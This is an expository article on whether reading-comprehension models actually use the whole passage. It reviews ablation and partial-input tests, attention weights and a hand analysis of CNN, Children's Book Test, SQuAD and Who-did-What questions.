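# Do reading-comprehension models use the whole passage? Evidence from ablation studies and close analysis of datasets

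## Reading comprehension tests and what using a passage means

Machine reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing in which a system, called the reader model, receives a passage and a question about it and has to produce the answer. Computer scientists took the method from school tests. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, trace the data-driven version back to 1999, when Lynette Hirschman and colleagues compiled 600 reading questions for third to sixth graders. The datasets used to train neural networks are far larger, and most date from 2015 or later.

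Each example in a reading-comprehension dataset has a passage, a question and an answer, and researchers usually assume that a model must combine the passage with the question to get the answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) questioned that assumption in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* A model might find the answer in one sentence, infer it from the wording of the question, or have learned it already from its training data. The issue still matters beyond the early benchmarks because developers now routinely shorten a text before giving it to a language model. The common safeguard, according to Lei and Liu (2026) in *SELD*, is to check that the answer stays the same. How good that safeguard is depends on what an unchanged answer shows about the model's use of the passage.

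An invented passage will make the terms concrete:

1. The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871.
2. Its first keeper was Ada Finch and its second was Tom Reeve.
3. Finch had trained as a clockmaker, Reeve as a baker.
4. The lamp burned whale oil.
5. Every spring a boat brought whale oil to fuel the lamp.

### Question formats and scores

A cloze question is a sentence with one word or name removed, such as "The first keeper of the lighthouse was ____." The best-known set comes from the news site CNN. Its builders blanked one name in each of the bullet-point summaries that accompany articles, and replaced names throughout with numbered markers so that a system could not answer from what it already knew about the people. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and chance accuracy depends on the number of candidate answers. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A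 Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, count about 26 names per CNN article, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. A set built from children's books offers ten candidates per question, so chance is 10%. Who-did-What, another news set, averages 3.5 candidates, so chance is about 29%.

To answer an extractive question, a model copies text from the passage, such as "Ada Finch" for "Who was the first keeper?" The standard example is SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. Its two scores, exact match and F1, ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact-match score is 0. Two of the model's four counted words are right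 (a precision of 0.5) and both reference words are present (a recall of 1), so F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. Random guessing scores close to zero because a passage contains so many possible stretches of text. Rajpurkar and colleagues report 1.3% exact match and 4.3% F1 for guessing, compared with 77.0% and 86.8% for people, who lost most of their points by including or leaving out inessential words.

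In the multiple-choice format, the model picks an answer from a list. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains nearly 98,000 such questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, one of them correct, so blind guessing gives a chance accuracy of 25%. The options need not reuse any words from the passage. A model that has learned which sorts of options tend to be right can beat 25% without being given the passage.

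### Sufficient, necessary and redundant evidence

Take three questions about the lighthouse. When did it open? What had its first keeper trained as? What fuel did the lamp burn?

Text is sufficient evidence for an answer if a reader could give the answer from that text with everything else gone. It is necessary if the rest of the passage no longer yields the answer without it. For the opening date, sentence 1 is both. For the keeper's trade, sentences 2 and 3 are each necessary, and only the two together are sufficient. (The baker is there for a reason. If sentence 3 mentioned Finch alone, a reader could skip the business of who was keeper first, since the passage would name only one trade.)

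The fuel question is awkward because sentences 4 and 5 are each sufficient to answer it, and neither is necessary. Each is redundant, since the rest of the passage also supports the answer. If sentence 4 is deleted, an attentive reader can still answer "whale oil" from sentence 5, so the unchanged answer doesn't show that the reader had skipped sentence 4. Removing the information requires deleting both sentences. Even then, a model may say "whale oil" because many nineteenth-century lamps burned it. Lei and Liu give a similar case, in which the sentence "Drive on the right" is removed from a travel guide to the United States. A model asked about the side of the road can still answer correctly by giving its default answer.

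This kind of redundancy occurs in real data. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested the language model Qwen-3 8B on 51 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed the supporting paragraphs from the input, first one at a time and then together. In 13.7% of the questions, removing either paragraph alone did not change the answer, but removing both made the model fail. Testing only single deletions would have suggested that the model needed neither paragraph. The answer to one such question was a book series, and either of two articles was enough to identify it.

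Sometimes researchers can work out in advance which text is necessary. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this in *Load-Bearing Context* for 53 linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which the solver learns a few rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In a puzzle on Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it, so that example is necessary, or "load-bearing". In a puzzle on Abawiri, solvers don't need the third example because its words and grammatical pattern also appear in other examples. By looking for words that occur only once, they found at least one load-bearing example in 46 of the 53 puzzles. The count is approximate, since a solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from related forms.

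Reading comprehension datasets seldom offer anything so exact. They have evidence sentences that annotators marked as supporting the answer, and an annotator who marked only sentence 4 for the fuel question would have done the job properly. Lei and Liu write that annotated evidence "marks support, not necessity". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with marked evidence, had already made the same distinction. Marked evidence should be sufficient, but it may not be comprehensive, meaning that it may leave out other text that supports the answer. *ERASER* measures comprehensiveness by removing the evidence a model offers for its answer and recording how far the model's probability for that answer falls. Sentence 4 alone would score close to zero on the fuel question, even if the model had relied on it heavily.

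### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model doesn't use the whole passage" can mean any of the following:

1. The question needs only part of the passage.
2. A model can answer the question from part of the passage.
3. A model does answer from part of the passage, even when it has all of it.
4. The model ignores the rest.

The parts of a passage needed to answer a question depend on the text, and a person can identify them by reading. Each of the three lighthouse questions can be answered from only part of the passage, which is not a flaw. When crowdworkers sorted 500 RACE questions for Lai and colleagues, they put only 25.8% in the category that requires several sentences.

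Whether a model answers a question correctly doesn't depend only on whether it has the text the question requires. A weak model may get the opening date wrong even when given sentence 1, while a strong model may answer a question with less text than it seems to need. Majmudar and Filatova found that three leading language models often solved puzzle questions correctly after a necessary example was removed, although they had been instructed to abstain when information was missing.

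Testing what a model does with the full passage requires changing that passage. Swapping the names in sentence 2 makes Reeve the first keeper, so a model that uses the sentence should now answer "baker". A model that still answers "clockmaker" has taken the trade from sentence 3 without using sentence 2. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) follows this general approach, which Srikanth and Rudinger proposed a year earlier for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

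Saying that a model ignores the rest of the passage is a much stronger claim than saying that it answered from one sentence. Suppose a model takes the year 1871 from sentence 1 but switches to 1902 when someone adds "The lighthouse at Barrow Point opened in 1902." Its original answer came from a single sentence, but other sentences could still change it.

Most of the confusion in the literature comes from conflating what a model can do with what it does. The usual test is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of the input, such as the question or the passage alone. If it beats chance, the dataset contains a cue that gives away some answers. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for language inference, says such a score suggests that models learn to exploit the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) concludes only that the cue exists and leaves open whether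 models use it. This stricter reading seems right. Another model trained on the same data will probably pick up an easy cue, but the baseline's score can't confirm that it did.

A dataset can contain cues that let a model answer without understanding the text even when a partial-input baseline scores at chance. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng and colleagues (2019) added two code words to each sentence pair in a language inference dataset, one per sentence, so that only the combination revealed the label. In the extreme version of the dataset, models given one sentence could do no better than guess, but a model given both could score 100% by decoding the label from the code words, without understanding either sentence.

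### The tests

Researchers have six main ways of finding out how much of a passage a model uses.

- They withhold the question or the passage and compare the score with chance.
- They delete sentences or words, ideally alongside a control deletion, which removes an equal amount of other text and so separates the loss of evidence from the loss of length.
- They shuffle words or sentences, which keeps the vocabulary and destroys the grammar or the order of events.
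- They add a distractor, a sentence that resembles the answer without being one.
- They inspect attention weights, the numbers by which a model decides how much each word contributes to its next step.
- They read a sample of questions by hand and note what each one requires.

A model that must copy its answer from the passage cannot answer if the passage is simply removed, so for such datasets Kaushik and Lipton scattered the candidate answers among random words. In any test that removes text, one model that still answers correctly shows that the question can be answered without the missing part. A failure is weaker evidence because it may be peculiar to that model. The section on ten datasets sets out this rule formally.

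### Removing text at test time or before training

An ablation removes or scrambles part of the input, and there are two ways to run one. The first, which takes less compute, is to test a model already trained on normal passages on altered ones. The second is to alter the training passages in the same way and train a new model on them.

A model's score on damaged input can differ enormously depending on whether it was trained on such input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced 90% of the pixels in photographs with a uniform value. An image classifier trained on intact pictures fell from 76.7% accuracy to 0.5%, while one trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the input being unfamiliar, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most pictures.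 Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) found a smaller effect of the same kind with text in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They shuffled the words of SQuAD passages while keeping the answer phrase in one piece. The language model BERT fell from 91.5 F1 to 35.9 when only the test passages were shuffled, but scored 68.0 when it had also trained on shuffled passages.

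So a drop in score under test-time ablation reflects both lost information and unfamiliar input. Retraining largely removes the unfamiliarity, but, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the model being tested is then no longer the original one. The retrained score measures how much answer-relevant information remains in the altered text, not whether the original model used it. As a compromise, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes including altered inputs in training from the start, so that the same model is trained on both original and altered inputs.

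Retraining a large language model is rarely practical. One substitute is to put a few altered examples in the prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* using five language inference examples with the nouns removed. The altered examples helped no more consistently than normal ones.

### Attention as a weighted average

A model with an attention mechanism turns each word of the passage into a list of numbers, a vector, and does the same with the question. In the reader model of Chen and colleagues, each passage word *i* gets a similarity score *s*ᵢ with the question. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the word vectors **p**ᵢ:

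αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)  and  **o** = Σᵢ αᵢ **p**ᵢ

Suppose the question is about the keeper's trade and the passage has three words, "clockmaker", "trained" and "Finch", with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the word vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is their weighted sum, (0.76, 0.33), which is fairly near the vector for "clockmaker". The model computes its answer from that output.

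Attention weights may not show which words a model used, for two reasons. First, the weights always add up to 1, so removing "clockmaker" and keeping the other two scores the same raises the weight of "trained" to 0.73, even though nothing in the passage answers the question any longer. Second, the vector for a word in a real model already carries information about its neighbours, so a word with a tiny weight may still contribute through the word next to it. Researchers disagree about how far the weights can serve as an explanation, as the section on MovieQA discusses.

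### Above-chance retention

Raw scores make ablations hard to compare across formats, because a multiple-choice model that has lost everything still gets 25%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use a measure that corrects for this, above-chance retention:

R = 100 × (ablated score − chance) / (full score − chance)

Suppose a model scores 85% on four-option questions with the whole passage and 55% with half of it removed. The plain ratio, 55/85, suggests that the model keeps 65% of its performance. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives an above-chance retention, R, of 100 × (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 50. If the model scored 25% with half the passage removed, R would be 0, but the plain ratio would still be 29%. The correction hardly matters for extractive questions, where chance is near zero.

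R depends on whether words are removed only at test time or from the training data too. On MNLI, a language inference dataset with three possible labels, the language model RoBERTa scored 87.8% on normal text, 72.8% when nouns were removed only at test time, and 77.7% when they were also removed from the training data. R is therefore about 72 when nouns are removed only at test time and about 81 when they are removed from both.

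Plain accuracy can also mislead when a model defaults to one label on damaged input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items after the nouns were removed, up from 52% before. It retained 22% of its above-chance performance as measured by plain accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then subtracted each label's average score across all items, which cancels a constant preference for one label. The figure rose to 49%, so that preference had hidden more than half of the performance the model retained.

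## News articles: one hundred CNN questions read by hand

Before 2015, most reading-comprehension datasets were too small to train a neural network. MCTest, for example, had 660 short stories with four questions each, and ProcessBank had 585 questions. In 2015, Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind made questions by blanking out names in the bullet-point summaries of articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites, so they didn't have to pay anyone to write them. This gave them 380,298 training questions from CNN and 879,450 from the Daily Mail. The average CNN passage has 32 sentences and about 760 words.

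A system might fill such a blank without reading the article. Hermann and colleagues give the example of the headline "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", which any model trained on enough health news will complete with "cancer". Replacing names with numbered markers prevents this. Hermann and colleagues assigned the markers using software that finds names and identifies which expressions refer to the same person or thing, a task called coreference resolution. The numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't learn anything lasting about a particular number.

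Real names help a model. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) made the same replacement in questions from children's books, and their network's accuracy at restoring a missing name fell from 66.6% to 58.1%.

Anonymisation also changed the reading task. If an article gives a woman's full name in one sentence and only her surname ten sentences later, the software replaces both with the same marker, so the model no longer has to connect the sentences by working out that both names refer to her. But when the software made a mistake, the question could become impossible to answer. Chen and colleagues point out both effects, which bear on their results.

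### Two simple systems

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much understanding the CNN questions required. They built simple systems to see how well they would do, and they read a sample of the questions themselves.

The first system was a classifier that describes every name in the article by eight features and learns to rank the correct name above the others. It scored 67.9% on the CNN test questions, while the best neural network from Hermann and colleagues had scored 63.8%. (On the Daily Mail it was slightly behind, at 68.3% to 69.0%.) Chen and colleagues then left out one feature at a time and measured accuracy on the CNN development set, the questions reserved for tuning and analysis:

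| Feature left out | What it records about a name | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.1% |
| N-gram match | Whether the one or two words beside the blank also stand beside the name | 60.5% |
| Frequency | How often the name occurs in the article | 63.7% |
| Word distance | How near the question's words come to the name | 65.4% |
| Dependency parse match | Whether the name and the blank have the same grammatical link to the same word | 65.6% |
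| Position | Where the name first occurs | 65.9% |
| Sentence co-occurrence | Whether the name shares a sentence with another name or a verb from the question | 66.0% |
| Presence in the question | Whether the name also occurs in the question | 67.0% |
| Presence in the passage | Whether the name occurs in the article | 67.1% |

The n-gram feature matters most, and it covers at most two words on each side of a name. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.6 points, which probably understates how much the classifier depends on matching words, because word distance and the grammatical feature pick up many of the same matches. The two whale-oil sentences were redundant in the same way.

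Frequency is a different sort of cue because a classifier can get it by just counting names across the whole article, without using the question. News stories and their bullet points both mention the main characters repeatedly. Hill and colleagues list a baseline that always picks the most frequent name in the article, and it gets 33.2% of the CNN test questions right, compared with about 4% for a random guess.

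None of the eight features represents a chain of facts across sentences. A system can evidently answer two-thirds of the questions correctly without representing such a chain.

The second system was the attention network whose weighted average appeared in the previous section. It processes the article word by word in both directions. The similarity score between passage word *i* and the question is

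*s*ᵢ = **q**ᵀ**W p**ᵢ

where **q** is the question's vector and **W** is a grid of weights learned in training. From the weighted average the network predicts one of the names in the article. It scored 72.7% on CNN, or 73.6% after Chen and colleagues renumbered the markers in order of appearance, and 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

Hermann and colleagues had built a very similar network, which scored 63.0% on CNN. Chen and colleagues thought the only change that mattered was their simpler formula for *s*ᵢ. In the talk they also suggested, with a smiley, that they might just have tuned the settings better. A ten-point gain from such small changes is a reason to be careful about treating a model's score as a measure of how hard a dataset is.

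### The hundred questions

For the other half of the study, Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the 3,924 in the CNN development set and sorted them into six categories. The table shows the size of each category and how many of its questions each system answered correctly.

| Category | Questions | Classifier | Attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 13 (100%) | 13 (100%) |
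| Paraphrase | 41 | 32 (78%) | 39 (95%) |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 (74%) | 17 (89%) |
| Several sentences | 2 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| Coreference error | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Ambiguous or too hard | 17 | 2 (12%) | 1 (6%) |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

The categories are easiest to understand from examples, here with letters in place of the numbered markers.

In an exact match, the words around the blank also surround the answer in the article. For example, the article for the question "it's clear A is leaning toward ____" contains "it's clear A is leaning toward B in terms of doctrine", so a text search is enough to find the answer, B.

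A paraphrase question restates one sentence of the article in other words. One question was "____ says he understands why A won't play at his tournament". In the article, B says that A "called me personally to let me know" that he wouldn't be playing "here". To answer B, a system has to connect playing "here" with playing at B's tournament. Most of the gap between the two systems comes from this category, where the network got seven more questions right than the classifier.

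In partial-clue questions, no sentence in the passage fully matches the question, but one overlaps with it enough to suggest the answer. For example, the question "a TV movie based on A's book ____" goes with the sentence "A professed that his B is not a religious book". That sentence doesn't mention a film, but it shows that B is a book by A, which is enough to choose B as the answer.

One of the two questions that need several sentences is "he's doing a his-and-her duet all by himself, A said of ____". The article contains the remark about the duet word for word, but that sentence refers to the performer only as "he". His name is in the previous sentence, where A introduces B as someone "who will be doing some musical performances".

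Chen and colleagues treated the 25 questions in the last two categories as unanswerable. In one coreference error, a rapper cancels a show for an organisation that has different markers in the question and the article, because the software failed to recognise that both mentions referred to the same organisation. One question that was too hard asked for the missing name in "reasons stated for ____ plane crash". The article lists several people aboard a small aircraft. A reader who knew their names might remember which of them the crash is known for, but the markers hide the names.

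### A ceiling near 75%

If a person could not find the answer to a quarter of the questions, a model should struggle to score much above 75%. The attention network scored 74% on the sample, correctly answering 70 of the 75 answerable questions (93%) and four of the 25 unanswerable ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that more sophisticated language understanding could improve results on this dataset only slightly.

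Other researchers' results seemed consistent with this analysis. Chen and colleagues list five competing systems from June and July 2016 that scored between 73.3% and 74.4% on CNN. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016), which introduced one of the earlier competing systems, cites the analysis and says that its own combination of several models may be close to the maximum score.

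The 75% ceiling is approximate, though. With 25 unanswerable questions in a sample of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for their share runs from about 17% to 35%, which would put the ceiling between 65% and 83%. Models also get some unanswerable questions right. The classifier got six of the 25 and the network four, when random guessing would have got about one. A model can beat chance by guessing a frequent name, for example. One that answered all 75 answerable questions correctly and matched the network on the rest would score 79%. It is therefore not very surprising that five of Chen and colleagues' networks voting together reached 77.6%, or that a single model tested by Kaushik and Lipton two years later reached 77.8%.

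### How reliable is 2 in 100?

Only 2 of the 100 questions required information from several sentences, fewer than Chen and colleagues had expected. They inferred that answering usually means finding the one relevant sentence and working from that.

Two is a small count, so sampling error is worth working out. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the true share *p* at which a random sample of 100 would contain two or fewer such questions only 2.5% of the time:

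(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ + 4950*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹⁸ = 0.025

The three terms are the probabilities of drawing none, one and two. The solution is *p* = 0.070. The lower end, 0.002, is the share at which two or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The interval is 0.2% to 7.0%, or about 10 to 280 questions in the whole development set. Counting only the 75 answerable questions, it is 0.3% to 9.3%. Chance alone could make the count of 2 too low by a factor of three, but multi-sentence questions would still be rare.

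The labels are a bigger worry, because Chen and colleagues don't report how often two people sorting the same questions would agree. They did publish the label and file name of every question, so anyone can repeat the exercise. They put any question that fitted more than one category into the earliest in the list, and "several sentences" comes after exact match, paraphrase and partial clue. That rule is reasonable for counting questions that cannot be answered from one sentence, but it makes the result depend on what the person sorting them accepts as an answer from one sentence.

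The choice between a strict and a lenient standard matters most for partial clues. The sentence about A's book is enough for a good guess but doesn't establish that anyone made a film of it. It isn't sufficient evidence in the previous section's strict sense, and a careful reader might want a second sentence before choosing B. If all 19 partial-clue questions were like that, the number needing several sentences would rise from 2 to 21. That is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably much lower, since some of the 19 may have had no better evidence anywhere in the article. Still, the choice of standard changes the count much more than sampling error does. It doesn't affect the 54 exact matches and paraphrases, which make up 72% of the answerable questions.

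Some multi-sentence questions may also have ended up in the "too hard" category, and the markers had already linked some mentions that readers of the original article would have had to link themselves. The figure of 2 in 100 describes the anonymised questions, and it would be risky to apply it to news articles in general, or even to the same articles with the names left in.

### Five words at a time

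A system that could use very little context provides better evidence that the questions need little of it. Hill and colleagues had published a memory network, a model that stores pieces of the passage separately and compares each with the question. They tried pieces of different sizes on children's books. For filling in missing nouns and names, windows of a few words worked better than single words or whole sentences. They then ran the window version on CNN.

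Each time a name occurs in the article, the network stores a five-word window made up of the name and the two words on either side. It takes a similar window around the blank in the question and, according to Chen and colleagues, ignores the rest of the question. For the exact-match example above, the question window is "leaning toward ____ , says" (the comma counts as a word) and the window for B is "leaning toward B in terms". The network turns each window into a vector and computes a similarity score between the question window and each passage window. A softmax converts the scores into weights, and the answer is the name whose windows have the highest total weight.

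The articles have no labels marking which window holds the evidence, so Hill and colleagues used the network's own scores to select one. During training, the network takes the highest-scoring window around the correct name and learns to rank it above the windows around other names. This raised accuracy on the CNN test set from 60.6% to 66.8%. Excluding candidate names that already appeared in the bullet point raised it to 68.4%. That last gain comes from how people write summaries, since a bullet point seldom names the same person twice.

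A model that uses two words on either side of each name, plus a number for the window's position in the article, gets 66.8%, while Chen and colleagues' network gets 73.6% with access to the whole text. The two may not be right about the same questions, and some of the 66.8% will be lucky guesses. But very local matching was enough to get most of the accuracy that anyone had achieved on CNN.

### Needing one sentence and reading one sentence

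Chen and colleagues come close to saying that the models read only one sentence. They describe the systems of the time as more like single-sentence relation extraction (identifying how two things in a sentence are related) than like understanding a longer text.

The count describes what the questions need, so it doesn't establish what the models read. The scores by category can't show this either. Questions that need several sentences would be the informative category, but there are only two, and each system answered one correctly. The 95% confidence interval for each system's accuracy on them therefore runs from 1% to 99%.

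Chen and colleagues removed only features from their classifier. Removing sentences from the articles would have been more informative. Their network passes information along the whole article in both directions, so a word's vector could reflect something said many sentences earlier. Hill and colleagues suspected that, in practice, networks of this type mostly use a small stretch of text around each word. That is plausible and would explain why the window network came so close, but they offered it as an interpretation of the scores and didn't measure it.

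Even the window network uses more than one part of the article. It adds up the weights of every window in which a name occurs, and when Hill and colleagues made it rely on the best window alone, accuracy fell 4.8 points, from 66.8% to 62.0%. Several mentions may each have supplied some evidence, or the sum may simply favour names that occur often, which would fit the 3.4 points that the classifier lost without its frequency feature. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the model used more than one sentence, although most answerable CNN questions needed only one.

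### What became of the dataset

Researchers initially kept using CNN and Daily Mail as a test despite the criticism. Later in 2016, *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* reported results on both sets and on SQuAD. Researchers also used the articles to train systems to write summaries, with the bullet points as reference summaries.

For reading comprehension, the more direct response was to have people write new questions. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) did this for 12,744 of the CNN articles. Crowdworkers saw only the headline and bullet points and wrote questions about what they wanted to know. A second group then looked for the answers in the full text. Because the question writers hadn't seen the article, they couldn't copy its sentences, which was meant to produce fewer questions that a model could answer by matching words. The dataset has 119,633 questions,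 some of which have no answer in the article.

Trischler and colleagues sorted 1,000 of these with a variation on Chen and colleagues' categories and found that 20.7% required combining information from several sentences, about ten times the earlier 2%. When a question fitted more than one category, Trischler and colleagues chose the harder one, whereas Chen and colleagues chose the easier one. That difference alone could account for a good deal of the increase, though some of it must be real, given how differently the questions were produced.

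The original CNN questions were better at requiring both the question and the article. When Kaushik and Lipton withheld either one, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3% or lower, and they judged CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze datasets they tested.

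## Children's stories and toy tasks: tests with the question or passage withheld

Kaushik and Lipton tested models with the question or the passage withheld on five datasets: CNN, SQuAD, the Children's Book Test (CBT), the news dataset Who-did-What, and bAbI, a collection of tiny computer-generated stories. Papers introducing such datasets often didn't report how well a model could do with only the question or only the passage. Without that result, readers couldn't tell how much of a high score came from connecting the two.

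### How to withhold half the input

A model built to read a question and a passage needs both to run, so Kaushik and Lipton kept each model's architecture unchanged and replaced one of the inputs with uninformative text.

For the passage-only test, the researchers kept each passage with its answer but paired it with a random question. The lighthouse passage might get the question "Where is Mary?" with "whale oil" as the correct answer, so a model can beat chance only by using the passage. For the question-only test, they randomised the passage instead. Where a model has to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words, so the model had the candidates but no text supporting any of them.

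Kaushik and Lipton trained the models on the corrupted data, so the scores measure how much useful information is left in the input, as do those of the retrained image classifiers.

The table shows the results for the stronger models. For the first four rows, Kaushik and Lipton used the Gated Attention Reader. This network processes the passage several times, adjusting each word's vector to fit the question, and then adds up the attention on every mention of each candidate answer. For SQuAD they used QANet, one of the best systems of 2018. The last two columns give R, the above-chance retention.

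| Dataset | Chance | Full input | Question only | Passage only | R, question only | R, passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | 10% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 63 | 47 |
| CBT, common nouns | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 72 | 44 |
| CNN | 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 29 | 46 |
| Who-did-What | 32% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 28 | 58 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 4.3 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | 0 | 14 |

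(Kaushik and Lipton's own table gives the smallest loss on CBT names as 17.5 points, but 74.9 minus 50.6 is 24.3.)

CNN's advantage over the children's books appears only when the passage is withheld. Kaushik and Lipton think the numbered markers may be responsible. But the markers don't stop a model from guessing an article's main character, and models given only the passage keep about the same share of their accuracy on CNN as on CBT. Always choosing the most frequent name gets 33.2% on CNN, so counting names could account for most of the 38.3% passage-only accuracy.

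SQuAD does best on both tests, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. But its low question-only score may reflect how strange the artificial passages were, as well as how little the questions reveal about the answers. SQuAD has no list of candidate answers, so Kaushik and Lipton placed the answers to all the relevant questions among the random words. A model that could recognise these as answers would have had only a few to choose from, and should have been exactly right far more often than QANet's 0.6%.

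### The Children's Book Test

Hill and colleagues made each CBT question from 21 consecutive sentences of a children's book. The first 20 are the passage, and the 21st, with one word removed, is the question. They took 669,343 training questions from 98 books and kept five other books for the test set. The missing word is a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition. The model chooses from ten candidates, and the nine wrong ones are normally random words of the same type from the passage.

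In their example, Mr Baxter warns Esther, a new teacher, that Mr Cropper opposed hiring her and will take the boys' side against her. Cropper then drives Esther home and is perfectly pleasant. The passage ends with "Esther felt relieved", and the question is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little."

This passage has too few names to supply ten candidates, so the list is Baxter, Cropper, Esther and seven common nouns. The word "Mr." rules out everything except Baxter and Cropper, so a model with no passage has an even chance of being right. To do better, a model has to identify who gave the warning, which the final sentence doesn't reveal. Choosing the more frequent name would give the wrong answer, because Cropper's name occurs four times in the passage and Baxter's once.

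This example makes the question-only score of 50.6% on names less surprising, since a sentence from a story contains a lot of information about any word missing from it. *SCDE* (2020) points out that a single missing word leaves many grammatical and semantic cues in the same sentence. Partly for this reason, its dataset removes whole sentences from exam passages.

The passage-only score has a similar explanation. The question is the next sentence of the story, so it will probably mention whoever the story is currently about, and a model can guess that person without seeing the sentence. Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Who did What*, object that CBT tests story completion rather than reading comprehension. They think people may get only 82% of the missing names right because the next event in a story is often a surprise.

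The passage did not improve accuracy on verbs or prepositions. Kaushik and Lipton tested these with a key-value memory network, which is weaker than the Gated Attention Reader and similar to the memory network that Hill and colleagues ran on CNN. It scored 55.7% on verbs without the passage and 52.5% with it, and 56.9% on prepositions without the passage and 55.2% with it. Hill and colleagues had already found that people need the wider story to fill in missing names and nouns, but not verbs and prepositions. Some later researchers dropped both categories. *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering* (2018) gives as its reason that simple language models had already reached human-level performance on them.

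### Is the last sentence enough?

The best-known claim in Kaushik and Lipton's paper is that a model needs only the last of CBT's 20 sentences. The strength of the claim varies between versions. In the published abstract, they write that only the last sentence is "needed for accurate prediction", while in an earlier abstract they write "comparably accurate prediction". In the discussion section, they limit the finding to "some models".

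The evidence comes from one model, a version of the key-value memory network that stores the passage as whole sentences. Kaushik and Lipton gave it the question with either all 20 sentences of the passage or only the last one. The final column below shows results from their other version of the network, which stores five-word windows around the candidate answers, when it had the question but no real passage.

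| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence | No passage (window version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% | 29.1% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% | 32.4% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% | 55.7% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% | 56.9% |

Accuracy on common nouns falls by 6.8 points, almost a third of the model's original margin above the 10% chance level. This drop is too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points if the 10,000 test questions divide evenly among the four types. Accuracy falls by 3.8 points on verbs, rises by 3.8 on prepositions, and stays level only on names.

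The model is also least credible on names, where it gets 22.6% right with the whole passage and the Gated Attention Reader gets 74.9%. An unchanged score can mean that the missing 19 sentences weren't needed, or that the model couldn't use them when it had them. This is the weak-reader problem, and the second explanation looks much more likely here, because in all four rows the window version with no passage beats the sentence version with the whole passage. The sentence version is therefore a poor tool for finding out which sentences matter.

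The correct answers themselves don't establish much either. Suppose the model can work out some share *k* of the names from the last sentence and the question, and guesses among ten candidates on the rest. Then

*k* + 0.1(1 − *k*) = 0.228

which gives *k* = 0.14. So the result is evidence that about one name in seven can be restored that way, and some of those probably need only the question. It leaves open what the other six need.

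A better test would have been to give the Gated Attention Reader only the last sentence of the passage. Its accuracy on names falls by 24.3 points without the passage, so those 20 sentences contain useful information. Some of that information may well be in the last sentence, which is closest to the blank and usually about the same people, though in the example about Esther it clearly isn't.

### Who-did-What

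Onishi and colleagues wanted news questions that were harder to answer by matching words. To make each question, they took the first sentence of an article and removed a person's name, along with any description attached to it, such as "Apple founder" in "Apple founder Steve Jobs". For the passage, they used a search engine to find a different article about the same events, published within two weeks of the first. They rejected any passage with a sentence that shared more than 78% of its words with the question.

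They then filtered out easy questions. Before filtering, always choosing the first person named in the passage was right 60% of the time, and choosing the most frequently named person was right 61% of the time. Two simple statistical language models, which ignored the passage, got 53% and 43%. By discarding 49.9% of the questions, Onishi and colleagues brought all four methods down to 32% or 33%. Random guessing gets 32%. (One divided by the average of 3.5 candidates is 29%, but many questions have only two.)

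Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only model still scored 52.2%. The filter had removed the advantage of four particular guessing methods, but a trained network can combine cues or find new ones, which are hard to filter out if nobody has thought of them. For instance, being named first may not help predict which person is the answer on average, but it may help in certain kinds of articles.

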